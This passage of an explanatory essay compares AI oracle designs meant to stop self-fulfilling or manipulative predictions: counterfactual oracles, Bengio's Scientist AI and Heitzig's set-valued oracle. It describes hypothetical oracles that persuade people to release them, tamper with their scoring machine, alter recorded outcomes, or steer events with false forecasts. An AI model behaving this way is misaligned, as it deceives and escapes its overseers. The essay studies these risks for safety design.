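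Defenders replied that this works only while the trader expects the truth to come out in time. If the company were about to launch C and nobody had learned anything more, the contract would be worth 50 cents, and the trader should sell at any higher price. The market could therefore still lead to a good choice, even if its prices for unlikely options were wrong. The critics answered that nobody had stated the assumptions that would guarantee this, or proved that it follows from them.

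Both sides are partly right in the example. If traders discover the truth, the company launches C when C would succeed and A when it wouldn't, which gives an 80% chance of success and is better than always launching A. But a manager who looked at C's price a week earlier would have badly overestimated C's chance of success.

Random choice helps here too. If the company occasionally decides by lottery and settles only the bets on those decisions, the choice can't reflect anyone's hidden knowledge, and the price measures what the decision would cause. Clinical trials randomise for the same reason. The company again has to accept some bad launches, and because it refunds most bets, traders have less reason to research carefully.

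### Rules for human and AI forecasters

People who publish forecasts should state what response they assume. The forecast "the river will flood the town" turns out false if it makes officials raise the barrier, but adding "unless officials raise the barrier" keeps it true. Similarly, an AI system that estimates a coma patient's chances should specify whether it assumes continued treatment. In the bank run, where three forecasts would all be correct, the system could report all three and describe what readers would do after each, so that someone accountable for the result could decide which one to publish.

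This also separates forecasting from deciding, as does the protocol for a trial of *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* after cardiac arrest. An outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment a patient received gives the prognosis but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. The separation is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the product example, where the forecaster had no say in the launch but could still steer it by giving a false number.

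Organisations should score forecasters only where their forecasts have little influence on the outcome, or where randomisation has removed that influence. If the influence is small, even a forecaster that maximises its score will be only slightly wrong. If it is larger, a company could seal a random tenth of its forecasts until the outcomes are known, and score only those. It should choose which forecasts to seal after the forecaster has made them, because a system that knew in advance which ones would be scored would have no incentive to make the others accurate.

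Sealing a forecast tests how well a forecaster predicts events unaffected by people's reactions to the forecast, but not how well it predicts those reactions. This is close to asking an AI oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Sealing also withholds forecasts that might have helped someone. Hospitals can't ethically withdraw life support at random, so the best available evidence for them may come from waiting longer before acting on a prognosis, as in the German study. Developers who train an AI forecaster on sealed forecasts should also use only sealed forecasts to choose between its versions, or they will reward steering again.

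## Designs for AI systems that only answer questions

The counterfactual oracle, a design for AI systems that may one day predict and persuade far better than people do, also works by hiding a random share of forecasts and scoring only those. People act on an oracle's answers, and when a question has three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the oracle close to honest in every case. Researchers have therefore proposed changing which answers are scored, or not letting the oracle choose its answer.

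### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about an oracle's abilities. At least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from its isolated computer, and the oracle can find that answer. To make such an answer worthless to the oracle, they handle each question as follows:

1. The oracle passes its answer to a machine.
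2. The machine decides at random whether to hide the answer, which it does only rarely.
3. If it hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The machine waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
4. If it doesn't hide the answer, it switches the oracle off with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an "erasure". Let *a* be the answer, *x* the quantity it predicts, and *S*(*x*, *a*) the score. If *E* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

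*E* × *S*(*x*, *a*).

A manipulative answer can change *x* only if someone reads it, and then the reward is zero. When nobody reads the answer, the scoring rule rewards honesty as usual, so the best answer is the value of *x* that the oracle expects if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram. What happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design also works without a reward, using a system that only predicts how a sequence will continue.

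To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if no forecast was published. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would be correct once published is 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

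### A forecast for a world in which nobody read it

The main objection to the design is that someone who asks a question and reads the answer is never in the world the answer describes, a point Heitzig (2026) makes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*.

A counterfactual oracle's forecasts leave out the effects of people reading them, and how much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A flood warning can lead officials to raise the barrier and still be correct about what would have happened without the warning. An investor who wants to know next month's share price needs a forecast that accounts for how other investors will react to it, which a counterfactual oracle can't provide.

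In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run is 40% if the newspaper prints no forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 40%, and printing this lowers the chance to 35.5%, a modest error of 4.5 percentage points. The oracle did not have to choose among the three forecasts that would have been correct if printed, which were 10%, 60% and 90%. In the company experiment, where the response to forecasts was stronger relative to the original profits, every published forecast was too low by 30% of the original profit.

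The oracle is also limited to questions that a machine can score. For the machine to score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors would have to give the treatment even when the machine hid that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the machine hides the first oracle's answer. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict the effects of the second one's answer.

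A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, saw the same problem in oracles that belong to different people. Suppose ten newspapers each have an oracle and hide a tenth of its forecasts, choosing independently. When one newspaper hides a forecast, the chance that the other nine hide theirs too is one in a billion. Each oracle therefore learns almost entirely from cases where other newspapers published their forecasts, and together the oracles could drift towards a self-fulfilling answer. The newspapers could avoid this by hiding their forecasts on the same occasions, but rivals would have to agree to do so.

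Dai's post describes the design as ordinary supervised learning on a random sample of live questions. Unlike an oracle trained only on past questions, this one keeps learning as the world changes. As with sealed forecasts, the oracle can't tell in advance which answers the machine will score. But it learns slowly. If the machine hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. In the discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter feared that an oracle that learned this slowly might produce a persuasive message by accident, and that the many zero rewards might confuse it. Others suggested training it on past data first and skipping the update whenever people read an answer. These changes solve most of the practical problem, but they don't make the scoring machine secure.

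Alex Turner objected that a very capable oracle might tamper with the scoring machine, just as the system described earlier overwrites its stored loss. Dai thought this much less likely if the machine only compared two stored numbers, but later became less confident. The oracle might also try to change the recorded outcome so that it matched the answer. To rule this out, training would have to produce a consequence-blind oracle, which the reward does not guarantee.

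*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that only imagines its answers being erased, so no real answers have to be. The oracle gives the answer that would score best in an imagined world where nobody reads it. People can then use every answer, but the forecasts are only as good as the oracle's model of that world, which people might never observe.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers, none of which can contain a dangerous message. This doesn't help with self-fulfilling predictions, because people read every answer. An oracle limited to 10%, 60% and 90% couldn't write a persuasive speech to depositors, but it could still choose the figure that causes the bank to fail.

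### Scientist AI and consequence-invariance

The counterfactual oracle is meant to be safe even if it has the goal of escaping. Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in 2025, is meant to be a predictor that doesn't develop such goals. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is still developing it.

The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so when someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data record that this person wrote it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that many such pages would teach the Predictor more about the people who write them, without necessarily making it rate their claims as likely to be true. Stories about treacherous AI would likewise be evidence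 about what people write, and would give the Predictor no reason to imitate the AI in them.

The Predictor's training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of a released prediction never serve as a training signal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a predictor without this property to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Throwing the game helps the footballer only if the prediction is scored against the result. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, and they may not choose between saved versions by how well each version's released answers turned out.

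Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, in which training is consequence-invariant if swapping possible futures makes no difference to it, as long as the swap leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. When the published forecast of a move right is between 25% and 75%, the chance of moving right equals that forecast. Any forecast in that range makes itself true, so a predictor could use its forecasts to influence which way the counter moves.

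Left and right are mirror images here, so if a consequence-invariant predictor forecasts a 70% chance of moving right at position 3, it must forecast a 30% chance at position −3. It therefore can't steer the counter to position 5 from both 3 and −3, because that would require pushing right at both. It could still steer the counter to 0, because pushing left at 3 and right at −3 is symmetrical. The protection depends on how symmetrical the possible outcomes are, and the outcomes for a real bank are rarely this symmetrical.

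### Released predictions as interventions

The Predictor still has to account for what its answers would cause. Bengio and colleagues treat a released prediction as an intervention, meaning that someone sets its value from outside. If we treated a printed forecast of 90% as evidence, we might conclude that the bank was already in trouble, because newspapers usually have reasons for what they print. If we treat it as an intervention, the forecast changes only what depositors do next.

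The Predictor learns to answer questions such as "What would the chance of a run be if the newspaper printed 30%?" In the example, the answer is 24.6%. A separate program, the Scaffold, can ask this about many figures and find the ones that would be correct if published. The Predictor doesn't choose among them, and it gets no training signal from the figure the Scaffold releases. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem.

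If several figures would be correct, the Scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit beforehand. One rule, suggested by Bengio and colleagues, is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank run, that is 10%, and the bank would probably survive. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the least committal answer about the future. If this means the most uncertain one, the newspaper would print 60%, and the bank would be more likely to fail than survive.

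If no figure would be correct, the Scaffold can release one that comes closest. In the pandemic example, officials prevent an outbreak only if its forecast chance is above 50%, so the closest figure is 50%. The outbreak then happens, and the forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also applies a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and the Scaffold compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose again that the chance of a run is 40% without a forecast. Printing 60% would raise the log-odds by 0.81 and printing 90% by 2.60, while printing 10% would lower them. A guardrail that blocks any increase above 0.5 would allow only the 10% forecast.

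The data for a later Predictor may include outcomes that followed released answers. This creates a retraining loop, but unlike the newspaper group's monthly counts, the records would include the forecast that came before each failure. If the system had only ever printed 90%, a later Predictor would still have no direct evidence of what follows a forecast of 10%.

### What the safety argument proves

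Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They prove that the chance of training such a Predictor is at most

*C* × *R*.

They define *R* by imagining untrained Predictors with random settings, sorted into groups with similar losses. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

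The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *C* × *R*, so the dangerous share across all groups is also at most *C* × *R*. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this but no proof. They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards dangerous Predictors, and that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

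The example given for the second argument is a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and in a neural network they probably wouldn't be. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery in general could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if the training loss barely penalises harmful errors. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that *R* is large, but a failed search wouldn't prove that it is small. Random settings almost never produce a good Predictor, so it would be very hard to sample the low-loss groups that matter most.

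The argument also applies poorly to a bank run, because Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, and a single published figure may cause a bank to fail. The newspaper would have to rely on the guardrail and the Scaffold's rule for choosing among correct answers.

The framework also assumes that a Predictor with ideal beliefs would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is below the threshold. If these effects added up, 100 answers would raise a 1% chance of disaster to about 60%. The ideal beliefs are also only the best conclusions from the available data, so they may miss a real danger.

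LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as an argument that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the Predictor to act. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact.

Bengio and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In Scientist AI, one component proposes explanations in ordinary language and the Predictor must evaluate each step, so a hidden plan should either appear in the explanations or make them inconsistent. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

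### An oracle that reports a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, since people consult it in order to be influenced. The set-valued oracle still influences them, but it reports a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule, so it cannot choose among self-consistent answers, a freedom it might otherwise use to pursue a goal.

Let *f*(*C*) be the true chance of an event after the oracle reports the set *C*. If *C* is the empty set, ∅, the oracle has declined to answer, and *f*(∅) is the baseline. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

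*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Here *C*′ is any subset of the reported set, including the empty set and the whole set. A reader may narrow the reported set to any such subset and act on it. The reported set must contain exactly the chances that result from these choices.

A weaker requirement, that the chance after the oracle reports *C* lies in *C*, would still leave the oracle a choice. In the bank run, it could satisfy the requirement by reporting only 10%, only 60% or only 90%. It could also report the whole range from 0 to 100%, which would give readers no information.

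There may be several strongly self-consistent sets, but one is always contained in all the others, and the oracle must report it. Heitzig uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about order-preserving operations, to prove that this set exists. The theorem applies because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions that its parts produce.

The oracle finds this smallest set by starting with the baseline and repeatedly adding the reactions to every part of the set so far. If the baseline in the bank run is 40%, it adds 35.5%, the true chance after a forecast of 40%. Some sets need infinitely many steps, so Heitzig adds their limits to give the process an end point.

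In Heitzig's example, an oracle predicts whether a startup will succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct. With a baseline of 40%, the smallest set consisted of a range from 10% to about 26% and separate points scattered up to 40%. Because the set can be broken up like this, Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only a single range.

This range is easy to calculate if higher forecasts never lower the true chance, and if reporting a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. It then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach from there. With a baseline of 40%, the corrections in the bank run go to 35.5%, 30.4% and 25.0%, and approach 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%". The bank's response curve meets the condition on higher forecasts everywhere above about 0.7%, which is enough for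 all the baselines below:

| Chance with no answer | Reported range | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5–10% | 8.5–10% |
| 40% | 10–40% | 10–35.5% |
| 59% | 10–59% | 10–58.8% |
| 61% | 61–90% | 61.2–90% |
| 70% | 70–90% | 71.8–90% |

The oracle has no choice of forecast to exploit, but the bank may still fail. If the baseline is 70%, the oracle has to publish a range that keeps depositors frightened, even though a forecast of 10% would also have been correct. The rule favors neither high nor low probabilities, regardless of which outcome is better for people.

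Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that must include every fixed point. In the bank run, it reports "10% to 90%" for any baseline in that range. This treats the possible outcomes more evenly, but it gives depositors very little to act on.

The baseline is also hard to define. Depositors might be alarmed if a newspaper refused to discuss a bank, so the chance after a refusal could differ from the chance if nobody had asked. Near 60%, a small error in estimating the baseline moves the whole range from one side to the other. An oracle with a hidden goal could exploit this by giving false estimates to the program that calculates the range. Heitzig raises a related open question, which is that the oracle has to estimate the reaction to every set it might report, but only the set it reports is tested.

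Heitzig proposes the rule partly as an addition to Scientist AI, where it could replace human judgement in choosing among correct answers. The rule doesn't fit exactly, because it produces several figures and the Scaffold releases only one.

### Objections to all three designs

Developers can bring steering back by comparing finished systems. Suppose a company tests two oracles on separate groups of banks that each have a 58% chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. One oracle correctly forecasts 58%, while the other mistakenly forecasts 70%. Their expected scores under the quadratic rule, where higher is better, are:

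| Forecast | If hidden | If published |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.513 | 0.511 |
| 70% | 0.484 | 0.594 |

If the company compares the oracles by their published forecasts, it would keep the one that frightens depositors, because that oracle makes the outcome more predictable. It would choose the accurate oracle if it compared forecasts that were kept hidden. Consequence-invariance forbids LawZero's own developers to compare published forecasts this way, but a newspaper choosing between suppliers could still do so. The same problem can affect a set-valued oracle if its developers choose the reporting rule or the underlying predictor by the accuracy of the oracle's published answers.

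Using only hidden forecasts doesn't fully solve this. If each oracle has its own group of banks for a year, its published answers can make later questions easier, including questions where its answers stay hidden. A comment on Dai's post describes an extreme case in which an algorithm scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. In the long run, this algorithm keeps models whose behaviour also leads to success on future questions. Testing all the oracles at the same banks would reduce this selection pressure, as testing the railway models at a single station did.

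None of the designs stops people from acting on an answer. If the baseline is 70%, the counterfactual oracle publishes 70% and the set-valued oracle publishes "70% to 90%", so a run remains likely in both cases. Only Scientist AI, with a rule that prefers the least harmful correct answer, would print 10% and probably save the bank. The rule lets the Scaffold steer events openly, which is easier to check than a hidden preference inside a network, but people still have to decide which harms count and who sets the rule. Depositors who learned of the rule might also respond differently to a reassuring forecast, and the Predictor would have to account for that.

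People can also use any accurate predictor to build a system that pursues goals. A program could propose thousands of plans, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to make money, and carry out the best. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise that the whole system would then have a goal even though the predictor has none. LawZero's answer is to put the goals in code that people can inspect and to let the guardrail block harmful plans. But if the guardrail wrongly approved 1% of harmful plans at random, a program that kept proposing new ones would get one through after about 100 attempts on average. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their theorem covers such systems, and LawZero is still studying their safety.

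A counterfactual oracle is less useful to such a program, because a forecast about a plan can be scored only if someone hides the forecast and then carries out the plan. A set-valued oracle could still guide such a program, for instance by giving the lowest success rate to expect from each plan.

All three designs trade some usefulness for safety. The counterfactual oracle learns slowly and withholds some answers. The set-valued oracle may report a range too wide to guide a decision. Scientist AI sometimes refuses to answer. Its developers also can't train the Predictor by rewarding it for results in the world, which is how current models learn to carry out long tasks.

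Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a system that only answers questions would lose to more active competitors. They reply that the surrounding code can search databases, use tools and gather information while the Predictor remains neutral. This is plausible for answering scientific questions, but they haven't shown that it would match a system trained directly to act. Testing this would be more expensive because they plan to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

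The loss is smallest where answers have little influence on what they predict. For a question about a comet, the counterfactual oracle describes the world its readers live in, and Heitzig proves that the set-valued oracle's answer narrows to a single number.
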